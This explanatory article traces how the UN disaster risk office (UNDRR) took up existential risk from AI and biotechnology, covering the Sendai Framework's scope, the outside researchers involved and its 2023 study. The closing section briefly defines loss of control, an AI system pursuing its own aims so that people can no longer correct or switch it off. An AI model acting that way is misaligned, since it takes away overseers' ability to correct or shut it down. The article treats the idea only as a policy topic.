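# How the UN disaster risk office took up existential risk, artificial intelligence and biotechnology

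## What UNDRR does and whether its mandate covers existential risk

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps governments prevent disasters and limit the harm they do. Most of its work concerns floods, earthquakes, storms, droughts and heat. In 2023 it also published two works about disasters on a far larger scale. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) dealt with artificial intelligence and biotechnology as threats to humanity as a whole. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could grow into worldwide catastrophes. Whether UNDRR's mandate covers such dangers depends on what UN member states have agreed and on the meaning of words such as "hazard" and "infrequent".

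### Powers, money and staff

UNDRR began as the secretariat that the UN General Assembly created in 1999 for its International Strategy for Disaster Reduction. It is based in Geneva and has regional offices. Its head, currently Kamal Kishore, holds the title of Special Representative of the Secretary-General. Its strategic framework for 2026 to 2030 lists six core functions: coordination within the UN system, intergovernmental processes, convening, capacity development, technical guidance, and advocacy.

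UNDRR's annual report for 2025 shows what this mandate involves in practice. In June 2025 UNDRR convened the Global Platform, the recurring world conference on disaster risk, which brought more than 3,000 people from 177 countries to Geneva. It runs the Sendai Framework Monitor, through which governments report their disaster losses, and 171 countries had used it by the end of the year. The 2025 edition of its Global Assessment Report put the full annual cost of disasters above US$2.3 trillion, compared with a usual estimate of about US$202 billion for direct losses alone. UNDRR also trained 11,370 people and gave technical assistance to 94 countries. With the International Science Council, a federation of scientific academies and unions, it keeps a reference list of hazards, which now has 282 entries according to UNDRR's *The DRR glossary*.

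UNDRR cannot give orders. It has no power to license a laboratory, inspect a data centre or fine a government that ignores its advice. Reporting is also voluntary. Of the 171 countries that reported, 115 gave complete returns on the five targets that also feed into the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

UNDRR also has a small budget. It received US$49.4 million in 2025. Over 2024 and 2025 it received US$107.4 million, about a fifth less than the US$135 million it said it needed. Voluntary contributions make up 99.9 per cent of its funding, and donors earmark most of that for particular purposes. In 2025, nine governments gave a total of US$14.4 million without such conditions, 29 per cent of that year's funding. To take up a new subject, UNDRR therefore needs either a donor who wants to fund it or a share of this small unrestricted budget. By comparison, insurance and catastrophe bonds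 paid Jamaica more than US$240 million after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, nearly five times UNDRR's income for the year.

UN vacancy notices differ on the size of the staff. One, reposted as UNTalent's *Programme Management Officer*, gives "over 160", and another, on UNjobnet, gives "over 120". Either way, this is a small organisation that works by influencing other people's decisions.

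### The Sendai Framework

The decisions that matter most to UNDRR are those of the states that adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. According to the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), it followed the Yokohama Strategy of 1994 and the Hyogo Framework, which 168 states adopted in 2005 for the ten years to 2015. The Sendai Framework runs to 2030. It is not a treaty, and states are not legally bound to meet it.

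The Sendai Framework has four priorities: understanding disaster risk, strengthening the governance of that risk, investing in reducing it, and preparing to respond and to rebuild better afterwards. It also sets seven global targets. Four are to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, economic loss relative to GDP, and damage to critical infrastructure and services. The other three are to increase the number of countries with national and local risk reduction strategies, expand international cooperation, and widen access to early warnings. UNDRR tracks progress on the targets with 38 indicators.

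The scope of disaster risk reduction "broadened significantly" at Sendai in 2015, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, to include human-made hazards as well as natural ones, along with related environmental, technological and biological hazards. This was the important change for existential risk, because without it a disaster agency would have found it much harder to justify a study of artificial intelligence.

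### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. UNDRR's *Definition* describes a hazard as "a process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society and the economy, or degrade the environment. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in places a hazard can reach. Vulnerability consists of the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm.

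An invented example shows how hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine. A river floods a plain where 1,000 people live in mud-brick houses with no warning system, and one in fifty of them dies, which is 20 deaths. If half the people had moved uphill beforehand, exposure would have halved and the same flood would have killed 10. If everyone had stayed, but sirens and stronger houses had cut the death rate to one in 500, vulnerability would have been lower and the flood would have killed two. With both changes, it would have killed one. The hazard is the same in every case, and the flood would not have been a disaster if nobody had lived on the plain.

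UNDRR's *Our work* says fatality rates are eight times higher in countries without early warning systems that cover many hazards. The annual report for 2025 says they are six times lower in countries with comprehensive systems. It also notes that countries with good warning systems tend to have better government, so the warnings alone do not explain the difference.

When a disaster is global, reducing exposure is nearly useless, because people cannot move away from a pandemic that reaches every country. Reducing vulnerability still matters a great deal. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned as background to the 2023 briefing note, describe an asteroid example that Shahar Avin and colleagues worked out in 2018. The asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it.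 Dust from the impact blocks sunlight over a large area, and the world's food system fails. Most of the harm occurs because billions of people depend on a few harvests, so a society with large food reserves or crops that tolerate darkness would fare better. The review also cites 2021 work by Mani and colleagues on how smaller, regional volcanic eruptions could do global damage if they occurred near clusters of shipping lanes and submarine cables.

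Research on global catastrophes has mostly started from the hazard or the final death toll. Stauffer and colleagues argued that the steps in between deserve more attention, because someone might be able to interrupt the process there. This focus on the intermediate steps is the disaster field's main contribution to the subject. Unlike earthquakes, artificial intelligence and engineered organisms are hazards that people make, so people can also make them differently or not at all.

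### How large a catastrophe

Stauffer and colleagues defined existential risks as events that could, directly or indirectly, cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". They defined global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to disaster beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. Such an event could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but recovery would remain possible. They generalised the part about control from an earlier definition that covered only biological risks.

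These terms are not settled. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) writes in *Extinction of the human species* that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". Sundaram and Mani, who also helped write the briefing note, are not quite consistent on how the two terms relate. They describe existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, but their working definition of global catastrophic risk requires less severe effects and a possible recovery, which would exclude existential risks.

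Sundaram and Mani trace one early threshold to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a global catastrophe. The 10 per cent figure came from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation and caught on as shorthand for a catastrophe of global scale. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a threshold of at least 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They wanted to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already lived through, and they kept 10 per cent for a lesser category, "global decimation".

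With a world population of about 8 billion, a 10 per cent threshold means 800 million deaths and a 25 per cent threshold means 2 billion. Stauffer and colleagues used estimates that COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people. The upper estimate exceeds the old threshold of 10 million but is far below either percentage threshold.

To convey the gap, they wrote that a global catastrophe would be "at least 100 times larger than COVID-19". This is wrong on their own numbers. A toll of 800 million deaths is about 133 times their low estimate for the pandemic (6 million) but only 40 times their high estimate (20 million). The figure of 100 seems to come from rounding the pandemic's toll to 0.1 per cent of humanity, or 8 million deaths, which is near the bottom of their range. "At least 100 times" would be correct for the 25 per cent threshold, since 2 billion is 100 times 20 million. The error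 does not affect the argument much, because even 40 COVID-19 pandemics at once would be outside anything modern governments have dealt with.

Sundaram and Mani's highest estimate for the influenza of 1918 is 100 million deaths, or 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, which is below the 10 per cent threshold. They count the Black Death of the fourteenth century as having crossed it, with a loss of more than half the global population. That figure looks too high, since estimates of about half usually refer to Europe alone. It is also hard to reconcile with the 25 per cent threshold, which Kemp and colleagues set specifically so that such precedents would fall below it. A lower figure for the Black Death would still put it above 10 per cent. Either way, the most recent fairly secure example is more than six centuries old, and there is none for human extinction.

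### What the scope paragraph covers

UNDRR's claim to cover existential risk rests on a short passage of the Sendai Framework, reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework at a Glance*. Under this passage, the framework applies to "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent" disasters, sudden or slow, with "natural or manmade" causes. It also applies to "related environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks".

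A government cannot argue that a danger falls outside the framework because it is rare or caused by people, and the text sets no upper limit on a disaster's size. An engineered pandemic would clearly be a large, infrequent, biological disaster. UNDRR's assertion in the 2023 study that existential risk falls within the framework's scope is therefore a fair reading of the text.

The terms "infrequent" and "large-scale" are hard to apply to existential risk. In the UN's disaster terminology, "infrequent" refers to probability and return period, the average interval between events of a given size. An engineer can estimate the return period of a severe flood from decades of river measurements, but no such record exists for an event that has never happened. The framework therefore includes such events but offers no way to rank them against next year's monsoon. The terminology uses "large-scale"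 for a disaster in which a society needs national or international assistance, which presumes that someone outside the disaster is able to help. Stauffer and colleagues argued more generally that the field's idea of a large-scale event takes too little account of global catastrophes.

War is harder to fit within UNDRR's mandate, because an annotation to the agency's definition of hazard excludes "the occurrence or risk of armed conflicts", which fall under international humanitarian law and national legislation. The definition has some authority, since the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed the recommendations of the expert group that drew up the terminology. Taken literally, the annotation would exclude nuclear war and the wartime use of a biological weapon or an AI system from the agency's remit, but not a laboratory leak or an AI failure in peacetime. This division is awkward for research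 on existential risk, because the same virus could escape by accident or be released on purpose. The briefing note uses the definition's main sentence without the annotation and counts international armed conflict among the hazards that could escalate.

The scope paragraph also doesn't specify who must act. Sundaram and Mani call it "almost impossible to state with certainty" who would have the duty to deal with catastrophes of this size, since none has occurred to show how the work would be divided. Governments mostly handle each hazard separately, with one set of institutions for disease and another for nuclear weapons.

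The targets give governments little reason to address extreme risks voluntarily. The target on deaths compares the average mortality rate of 2020 to 2030 with that of 2005 to 2015. A country that halved the chance of an engineered pandemic would do a great deal of good, but its mortality rate would not improve if no such pandemic occurred in either period. The country could get some credit under the targets for strategies and early warning, but these don't single out extreme risks. The literature review *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* points out that a single global catastrophe could undo the development and the capacity to adapt that countries have built up so far, and that researchers do not yet understand well how such events would affect the targets.

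Member states could address all of this in any successor to the Sendai Framework after 2030. The international research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk expects governments to begin negotiations on it in 2027 and notes that adoption will require broad political consensus (IRDR, 2026).

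## How outside researchers brought existential risk to the agency, 2021 to 2022

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, released *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), which included language on existential risk that any UN office could quote. Member states had asked him, on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, for recommendations on present and future challenges. Most of the report covers topics such as vaccines, climate, human rights and UN reform, but five paragraphs under the heading "Addressing major risks" deal with catastrophe.

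Guterres wrote that humanity gained the power to cause its own extinction at the start of the nuclear age. He saw further extreme, catastrophic or even existential risks in new technology, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people. He wanted these risks better defined and identified, but said the world could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. He supported this with the precautionary principle of environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is serious.

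Guterres proposed that the UN give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years. He also proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of arrangements that a large enough crisis would trigger automatically, rather than a standing body. He wanted preparations that would work for any kind of crisis, and his examples included a pandemic, a war, a biological attack and technology "gone awry". He did not name artificial intelligence there, but mentioned it in a separate passage on digital technology as something to regulate in line with shared values.

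The five paragraphs do not mention UNDRR or the Sendai Framework, and they were one official's proposals, not decisions by states. They gave UNDRR no assignment, but it later cited them. UNDRR's announcement for the second session of its *Global Risk Dialogue*, an online discussion of the 2023 briefing note, opens with Guterres's call for better definitions.

The fullest account of who persuaded Guterres's office to include the idea comes from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a small Geneva organisation, in a 2022 review of its first year. It credited the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that work on threats to humanity's survival. It wrote that they had helped "thanks to their personal contacts" in the Secretary-General's office. The Simon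 Institute claimed no part itself, which makes its account a little more credible, but it was praising its allies and named no official, meeting or draft.

There is some indirect support in the membership of an expert group that CSER set up in July 2021. It included David Kelly from the Secretary-General's office, so the two organisations were in contact at about the time the report came out, though that doesn't show who suggested the wording. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations* (finm and ab, 2021), a summary for followers of the effective altruism movement, called the UN's interest "unexpectedly strong", so the news evidently surprised some people who cared about the subject.

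The institute also wrote that *Our Common Agenda* had introduced existential risk to international policy discussion. This is an overstatement, because the UN's *Human Development Report* for 2020 had already included an article on existential risks to humanity.

### A two-person institute in Geneva

The Simon Institute opened in 2021 and hoped to draw most of its money and staff from effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them believe in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. The institute wanted governments and international bodies to take proper account of those people. It planned to concentrate until at least 2025 on existential risk, which it saw as the most urgent part of that work.

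Its method was to connect people. Staff would explain UN procedures to researchers and the research to officials, and bring both groups together at workshops and dinners. They made no policy recommendations, partly because they thought well-tested ideas were scarce, especially at the international level. They also chose to talk about risk in general rather than AI or engineered viruses in particular, since this suited international discussion and made it less likely that anyone would call them partisan. The general approach also fit UNDRR, whose framework covers every kind of hazard.

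The institute was a go-between with a goal of its own. According to the review, it saw a chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction at the heart of" institutions that can claim to represent all humanity. Its staff had found that talk of existential risk often put officials off, so they adapted their language to each audience and told their supporters that they did so.

In its first year it received only about CHF 144,000 (US$156,000), roughly a third of one per cent of UNDRR's income for 2025. One of its two leaders, Konrad Seifert, worked full time, but his salary was secure only until June 2022. The other, Maxime Stauffer, gave at most 60 per cent of his time because he depended on a job at the University of Geneva. A single contractor joined in March 2022.

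| Source of funds in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism funds | US$46,000, out of about US$600,000 requested |
| Swiss government, for a project on governing existential risk | CHF 50,000 |
| Geneva Science-Policy Interface, for a pandemic exercise | CHF 30,000 |
| Private donors | about CHF 68,000 |

These sums come to about CHF 190,000, more than the total the institute said it had received, so some of the money had probably been promised but not yet paid. The effective altruism funders limited their support because the institute had little record of doing policy work without accidentally causing harm. They funded a minimal version of the institute and asked it not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022.

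By the time of the review, the institute was asking for much more. It sought either CHF 600,000 to employ both men full time for two years or about CHF 4 million for a team that would work on *Our Common Agenda* until 2025. It said the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute to that agenda, and it planned to attend UNDRR's 2022 Global Platform.

One reader of the review, who had offered to be overly negative, asked what the institute's UN "mandate" involved. The reader also doubted that the UN mattered much, noting that the United States and Russia had agreed the New START nuclear treaty outside it and that the Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny budget. A harder objection to answer is that the institute did nearly everything jointly with others, so nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. The institute itself had called its estimates of impact "at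 best, educated guesses". The reader still thought a grant made sense as a long shot.

### The workshop and the expert group

CSER ran the project that reached UNDRR. The Templeton Foundation funded a CSER programme on the science of global risk from March 2020 to February 2023, part of which was meant to bring researchers and policy staff into regular contact. Clarissa Rios Rojas, who led this work, consulted 20 people between February and April 2021, formed the expert group that July, and asked the Simon Institute to help design and run its first workshop. The group met online for two days in October 2021.

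According to the Simon Institute, around 30 people took part, half of them existential risk researchers and half policy staff from international organisations. The membership list CSER later published suggests a less even mix, with 13 of the 31 members marked as academic and 18 as policy. But the policy members include Seifert and Stauffer themselves and someone from the Future of Life Institute, and some of the academics came from disaster research and had no background in existential risk. UNDRR had two members, Loretta Hieber and Adam Fysh, and the International Science Council had one, Megha Sud.

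Participants at the workshop thought researchers needed guides to agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention and training in how to write for officials. They suggested giving policymakers workshops, simulation exercises and a list of concrete policy ideas.

The Simon Institute reports that UNDRR and the International Science Council afterwards "explicitly stated an interest" in understanding global catastrophic risks better "as a result". Both organisations went on to work with CSER and the institute on the 2023 briefing note, so the interest was real. The claim that it resulted from the workshop is doubtful, because staff from both organisations were members of a group devoted to these risks and so presumably had some interest beforehand.

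The group held monthly meetings from January to May 2022, and the best attended was about the UN's planned Summit of the Future. In October 2022, 15 members met in Cambridge with five guests, including Mayleen Cabral from UNDRR's office for the Americas and the Caribbean. One of the ideas that most excited participants was a chief risk officer in the Secretary-General's office, who would put 80 per cent of the effort into preventing global catastrophes and 20 per cent into limiting their damage.

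The resulting report, *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023), appeared in February 2023. Two of its 11 authors, Fysh and Cabral, worked for UNDRR. Their authorship is the strongest evidence that UNDRR staff did more than listen, though it doesn't make the report UNDRR policy.

Rios Rojas and colleagues used the disaster field's formula, in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so they were borrowing ideas from the field as well as bringing ideas to it. They also suggested that UN agreements, possibly including the Sendai Framework, should expand where appropriate to cover global catastrophic risks. In its 2023 study, UNDRR instead asserted that existential risk already fell within the framework's scope.

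They also wrote that officials were not looking for research on global catastrophes, because the subject was on no existing policy agenda, and that anyone who wanted the research used would first have to explain to officials why it mattered. When UNDRR announced the first session of its *Global Risk Dialogue*, however, it wrote that it had partnered with the International Science Council, CSER and the Simon Institute "in response to this growing demand" from the international community. Both statements could be true, since *Our Common Agenda* had raised the subject's profile by the time of the announcement. But two of UNDRR's three partners had spent the intervening period trying to create that demand.

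CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* credits the expert group with prompting members to work with UNDRR and the Secretary-General's office. UNDRR's announcement confirms the collaboration but doesn't mention the group's role in starting it. CSER's main attempt to measure the group's effects was a July 2022 survey of the group's own members, which 20 of the 31 answered. Members who had found the group useless were probably less likely to reply.

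### What UNDRR had already written

The idea appeared somewhat earlier in UNDRR's own documents. In September 2019, UNDRR and the International Science Council drafted a discussion paper, *Global research priorities in support of risk informed sustainable development* (2019). The paper refers often to systemic risk, the danger that failure in one part of a connected system spreads to the rest. It warns of damage to the life support systems of large parts of society but does not use the word "existential".

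The discussion paper led to a research agenda, ISC-UNDRR-IRDR's *A Framework for Global Science in Support of Risk-informed Sustainable Development* (2021), which does mention existential risk. The agenda describes new fields that study events that could cause humanity, or parts of it, to collapse, and gives CSER as its example. Its section on measurement calls for a better understanding of existential risks, because the uncertainty is often very large and researchers may not know important aspects of the danger. Rios Rojas and colleagues point out that the agenda's research priorities also include how to define and manage such risks and what kinds of governance might suit them.

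The dates matter for the Simon Institute's claim. Work on the agenda ran from late 2019 to mid-2021. Reviewers commented on a complete draft in April 2021, and a near-final version went to a conference in June. It was published in November, a month after the workshop. Unless someone added the passages on existential risk in the last few months before publication, UNDRR had put its name to a research programme on the subject before the workshop took place.

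This does not rule out influence from Cambridge. Ben Payne, who coordinated the agenda, was also one of the 20 people CSER consulted in early 2021. He joined the expert group and became the second author of its report. Jenty Kirsch-Wood, one of the agenda's editors, later co-wrote the 2023 briefing note. A handful of people moved between the two projects and could easily have passed the idea along months before any workshop. The pandemic probably helped too, since the agenda repeatedly cites COVID-19 as proof that existing ways of managing risk had failed.

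The agenda's idea of existential risk was also looser than CSER's. Its opening summary describes risks that "seem existential" because they threaten many communities and livelihoods and, ultimately, humanity itself, and most of its examples are environmental or social. It treats artificial intelligence mainly as a promising tool for analysing complex risks, though one that lacks judgement and raises ethical and legal problems. Two years later, in 2023, UNDRR published a study of AI as a threat to human survival.

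A commenter in an online discussion instead credited James Throup and Virginia Murray, saying that UNDRR took up existential risk under the Sendai process largely because of them. Throup worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

Murray plausibly played a part. She was head of global disaster risk reduction at Public Health England, and the *UNDRR / ISC Sendai Hazard Definition and Classification Review* (Murray 2020) records that she chaired the working group that reviewed which hazards the Sendai Framework covers. The resulting list had more than 300 entries and included most biological and technological hazards and some social ones, as well as floods and storms. A natural next question was which of these hazards could grow into a global catastrophe, and the 2023 briefing note addressed that question. But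 chairing the review does not show that she pressed UNDRR to study existential risk.

The comment is the only evidence about Throup. Another ALLFED researcher, Juan García Martínez, attended the October 2022 workshop and co-wrote the CSER report. This confirms that ALLFED was involved by then, but not that it was first.

### Papers for the 2022 Global Assessment Report

Researchers also wrote about catastrophe in background papers for the 2022 edition of UNDRR's Global Assessment Report. One of them, UNDRR's *The need for a new narrative* (2022), criticizes the usual way of assessing risk. Suppose a city faces a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood costing US$100 million. The expected loss is US$2 million a year, and a wall that prevents the flood is worth building if it costs less than that per year. The paper argues that such precise calculation does not suit global risks that spread through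 many systems, and that nobody should trade existential risks off against other goals. Decision-makers already make that trade without admitting it, by continuing business as usual to the detriment of the future.

Instead of formal assessment, the paper proposes fixed limits that society should not cross and a version of the precautionary principle, which Guterres had also invoked. These are hard to apply because almost any policy might slightly raise or lower some existential risk. A government with a fixed budget still has to divide its spending between pandemics and nuclear war, and it can't use a ban on trade-offs to decide how much each should get.

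*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* describes four possible worlds, based on whether humanity has crossed the planetary boundaries and whether the risk of global catastrophe is high or low. Planetary boundaries are limits on nine environmental processes, such as climate change and ocean acidification, beyond which the Earth may no longer be safe for human societies. Global development targets escape harm only in "Stable Earth". If nothing changes, "Earth Under Uncertainty" and "Earth Under Threat" tend towards the fourth world, "Global Collapse".

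The four worlds are a way of organising arguments. The paper attaches no probabilities to them, so a government cannot use it to judge how likely collapse is or how soon it might come. It calls on UNDRR's member states to put appropriate targets into the agreement that follows the Sendai Framework, and it favours prevention over response because prevention uses fewer resources. Its table of possible catastrophes lists artificial intelligence under unintended consequences and biotechnology under hostile acts, but the paper examines the environmental boundaries in far more detail than either technology.

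## The 2023 study on AI and biotechnology

*Existential risk and rapid technological change* is a 61-page study that UNDRR had posted online by 17 March 2023, among the submissions to the midterm review of the Sendai Framework. Governments met at the General Assembly to conclude the review about two months later. The study was material for them to consider, but they did not negotiate its text and are not bound by it. UNDRR published the review's own findings and recommendations separately, in *The Report of the Midterm Review*. It filed the study under ecosystems, systemic risk and the link between science and policy, although the subject was technology.

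In its summary of the study, UNDRR said that the worst case at a global scale is increasingly likely and that technology is driving the increase. It placed both existential risk and technological hazards within the Sendai Framework. It also said that the risks of emerging technologies used to be small in most cases compared with their benefits, but no longer are, and that faster technological change is making it harder for those who govern risk to keep up. The study focused on biotechnology and artificial intelligence as "major drivers of accelerating change".

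### Who was behind it

UNDRR listed itself as the study's source and named no individual authors. The best clue to who wrote it is a talk with the same title and subtitle as the study, which Maxime Stauffer of the Simon Institute gave on 4 May 2023 at an online workshop run by the research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR). Jenty Kirsch-Wood, UNDRR's head of global risk management and reporting, opened the workshop. IRDR published a record of it, *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023). The agenda that IRDR circulated gives only the Simon Institute as Stauffer's affiliation.

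The institute therefore very probably wrote the study or a large part of it, which makes the study a weaker sign of what UNDRR itself thought. The institute had told its supporters that it wanted to put existential risk reduction at the heart of international institutions. Less than two years after the institute opened, UNDRR published the argument that its existing mandate already covered the subject. The argument could still be right, and UNDRR did choose to publish it under its own name, but the study is poor evidence that disaster specialists had independently come to the same view.

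Stauffer's talk was one of five, each planned to last about eight minutes, and 108 people from 52 countries attended. According to IRDR's record, Stauffer argued that rapid technological change could create new and extreme hazards and feed the drivers of existential risk, "such as nuclear power and biotechnology". "Nuclear power" may be a note-taker's error for "nuclear weapons". Stauffer then discussed AI and the slowness of regulation, and proposed three improvements to how countries carry out the Sendai Framework. Only one is identified in the record, a stronger focus on technological hazards. The recorded questions from the discussion afterwards were about how new technology could help disaster work, especially early warning.

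The claim about the framework's scope is sound for technological hazards, which the framework names outright, and a fair reading for existential risk. But governments had already had eight years to use that scope. If Stauffer still had to propose that they pay more attention to technological hazards, the framework's wording was not what held them back.

### Whether the worst case is becoming more likely

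UNDRR wrote of "growing evidence" that an existential catastrophe is increasingly likely. The literature has grown, but this doesn't show that the evidence has, because a field can grow when it finds donors or when a pandemic makes its subject topical. Sundaram and Mani searched the Scopus database of academic publications and found 455 documents that used the term "existential risk" and 131 that used "global catastrophic risk", with a steep rise from about 2010. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 64.8 per cent of the recent work, and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent.

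The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the people the Simon Institute credited with bringing the idea to Guterres's office. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 6. The largest single risk was AI that is not aligned with human aims, at about 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30 each.

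The three estimates add up to 1 in 6 (3/30 + 1/30 + 1/30 = 5/30), which is practically all of Ord's total. AI and engineered pandemics alone make up four-fifths of it. Anyone who accepts the estimates has a good reason to study the two technologies that UNDRR chose.

Sundaram and Mani report several reasons to be cautious about Ord's figures. Ord conceded "significant uncertainties", and in 2022 Seth Baum criticised the figures as subjective estimates that took too little account of the evidence, including the evidence in Ord's own book. Mani and Michael Cassidy argued the same year that Ord had badly underestimated the risk from volcanoes. Ord put it at 1 in 10,000 this century, while they put the chance of an eruption that could threaten civilisation as high as 1 in 6. They worried that low figures lead funders to neglect a hazard.

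That comparison isn't quite fair to Ord, who was estimating the chance of an eruption that destroys humanity's future. Eruptions that could threaten civilisation are much more common, and both numbers could be correct if civilisation would survive nearly all of them. The dispute shows how easily people misunderstand each other here, since "1 in 6" refers to a kind of eruption in one case and to the ruin of humanity in the other.

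A single estimate for one century can't show a trend, so none of this tests the word "increasingly". The age of the hazards is better evidence. Asteroids and volcanoes have threatened people for as long as people have existed, and humanity has survived, so the natural risk per century is probably low. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI are all recent. Unless better defences have offset the added risk, the total must have risen since the early twentieth century, mostly because of technology. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that is consistent with this, rating the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low and that of human-made dangers as much more uncertain.

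This argument is reasonable for the long run but much weaker for the years just before 2023. Some technological dangers have shrunk; the world has far fewer nuclear warheads than in the 1980s. Technology also reduces risk. Vaccines make a new disease less deadly, and a spacecraft might one day push an asteroid off course.

There is also a gap between a terrible event and the end of humanity. Ord did not set out how a pandemic would kill everyone, or what else would have to go wrong along the way. Sundaram and Mani describe one attempt to fill such gaps, by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel in 2013, which divides a path to extinction into phases:

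1. A trigger brings down essential global institutions, such as those for food and health, and the population falls quickly.
2. Civilisation and its technology collapse, and the survivors live in isolated enclaves.
3. The few who remain cannot adapt, and ordinary natural disasters finish them off.

An engineered virus could plausibly start the first phase. The claim that extinction is increasingly likely also assumes that the later phases are likely enough to follow, and that assumption has the least evidence behind it. UNDRR would have had better support for a claim about global catastrophes, which need only the first phase.

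### Whether the risks are still small beside the benefits

UNDRR's statement about risks and benefits, "That is no longer the case," means only that the risks of new technologies have become too large to ignore in the comparison. UNDRR did not claim that these technologies now do more harm than good. It said in the same summary that they can bring society enormous benefits and help countries reach global development goals.

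Whether this is true depends almost entirely on very small probabilities. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year, which is large compared with the benefits of most inventions. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year, and a useful medical technology would easily outweigh it. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth, because such an event has never happened. The claim is therefore a judgement, but a defensible one, because even a modest chance that the higher probability is right would make the risk matter.

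The historical claim is weaker. Sundaram and Mani recount that physicists whose work led to the atomic bomb, such as Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer, were deeply uneasy about how people would use it. If the risks of new technology stopped being small at some point, they did so by 1945 at the latest. UNDRR's "often" allows for such exceptions, but UNDRR presents the change as recent in the next sentence.

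The comparison is also hard to reconcile with a background paper for UNDRR's 2022 Global Assessment Report, which argued that nobody should trade existential risks off against other goals at all. The 2023 study went back to comparing risks with benefits, as a ministry normally would when considering a new technology.

### Unintended effects, accidents and misuse

UNDRR described three ways in which new technologies do harm: they "usually" have unintended effects, "often" cause harm by accident and are "sometimes" misused. An unintended effect can occur even when a technology works as planned, whereas an accident involves some failure. The three are ordered by frequency, and the least frequent could still lead to the worst outcomes.

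In biotechnology, an unintended effect might occur when scientists release an insect modified to no longer carry a disease. The modification works, but the insect displaces another species that local crops depend on. In an accident, a laboratory worker might catch a virus under study and take it home. Misuse would mean deliberately creating or releasing a dangerous organism.

Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, highlighted misuse in its short account of the UNDRR report, and said new pathogens have become easier to create because genetic engineering costs less. Lower costs can make a technology more dangerous even if no one's intentions get worse, because more people can use it. If one person in a million would misuse a capability, the expected number of misusers is 0.01 when 10,000 people have it and 10 when ten million do. This example exaggerates the effect of price alone, since people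 also need the skill to use cheap materials, and a new pathogen may not be able to cause a pandemic.

Stauffer based the argument about AI on language, which people use to produce and exchange knowledge. Societies rely on shared knowledge to act together. AI may change how people use knowledge and how information spreads, and Stauffer argued that these changes could escalate into an existential risk if governance fails. On this account, much of the danger is unintended. Millions of people could use a helpful tool for ordinary purposes, with the eventual result that nobody can tell which reports to believe.

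Accidents with AI could be more direct. A system that helps run a power grid might respond wrongly to a situation that wasn't in its training and cut off a region's electricity. Sitra's example of misuse is closer to Stauffer's concern. Sitra warned that people can use AI to undermine trust and blur what is actually happening, which could worsen conflicts or lead to rash actions. For example, someone could release a forged video of a missile launch during a military standoff, when officials might have only minutes to decide whether it was real.

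In that last case, the missiles would kill people directly, and AI would have made their use more likely. *The Precipice* calls this kind of indirect cause an existential risk factor, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to AI. A risk factor may pose no existential risk directly, but it makes an existential catastrophe more probable or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. War between great powers is an example, because it could push countries to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

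A risk factor can matter as much as a direct threat. If the chance of a nuclear war in some decade is 2 per cent, and AI-generated confusion raises it to 3 per cent, AI accounts for a third of the risk without being a direct threat itself. The idea suits a disaster agency, which is used to asking what makes a hazard worse. Stauffer and colleagues took a similar approach in their September 2023 briefing note, where they treated AI as "a transformative process".

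### Loss of control over AI

None of the three accounts, UNDRR's summary, IRDR's record of Stauffer's talk and Sitra's account, mentions loss of control, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims of its own and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The study may still cover the subject, since an eight-minute talk omits most of a 61-page study. But the omission suggests that loss of control was not what UNDRR and Stauffer most wanted disaster specialists to remember.

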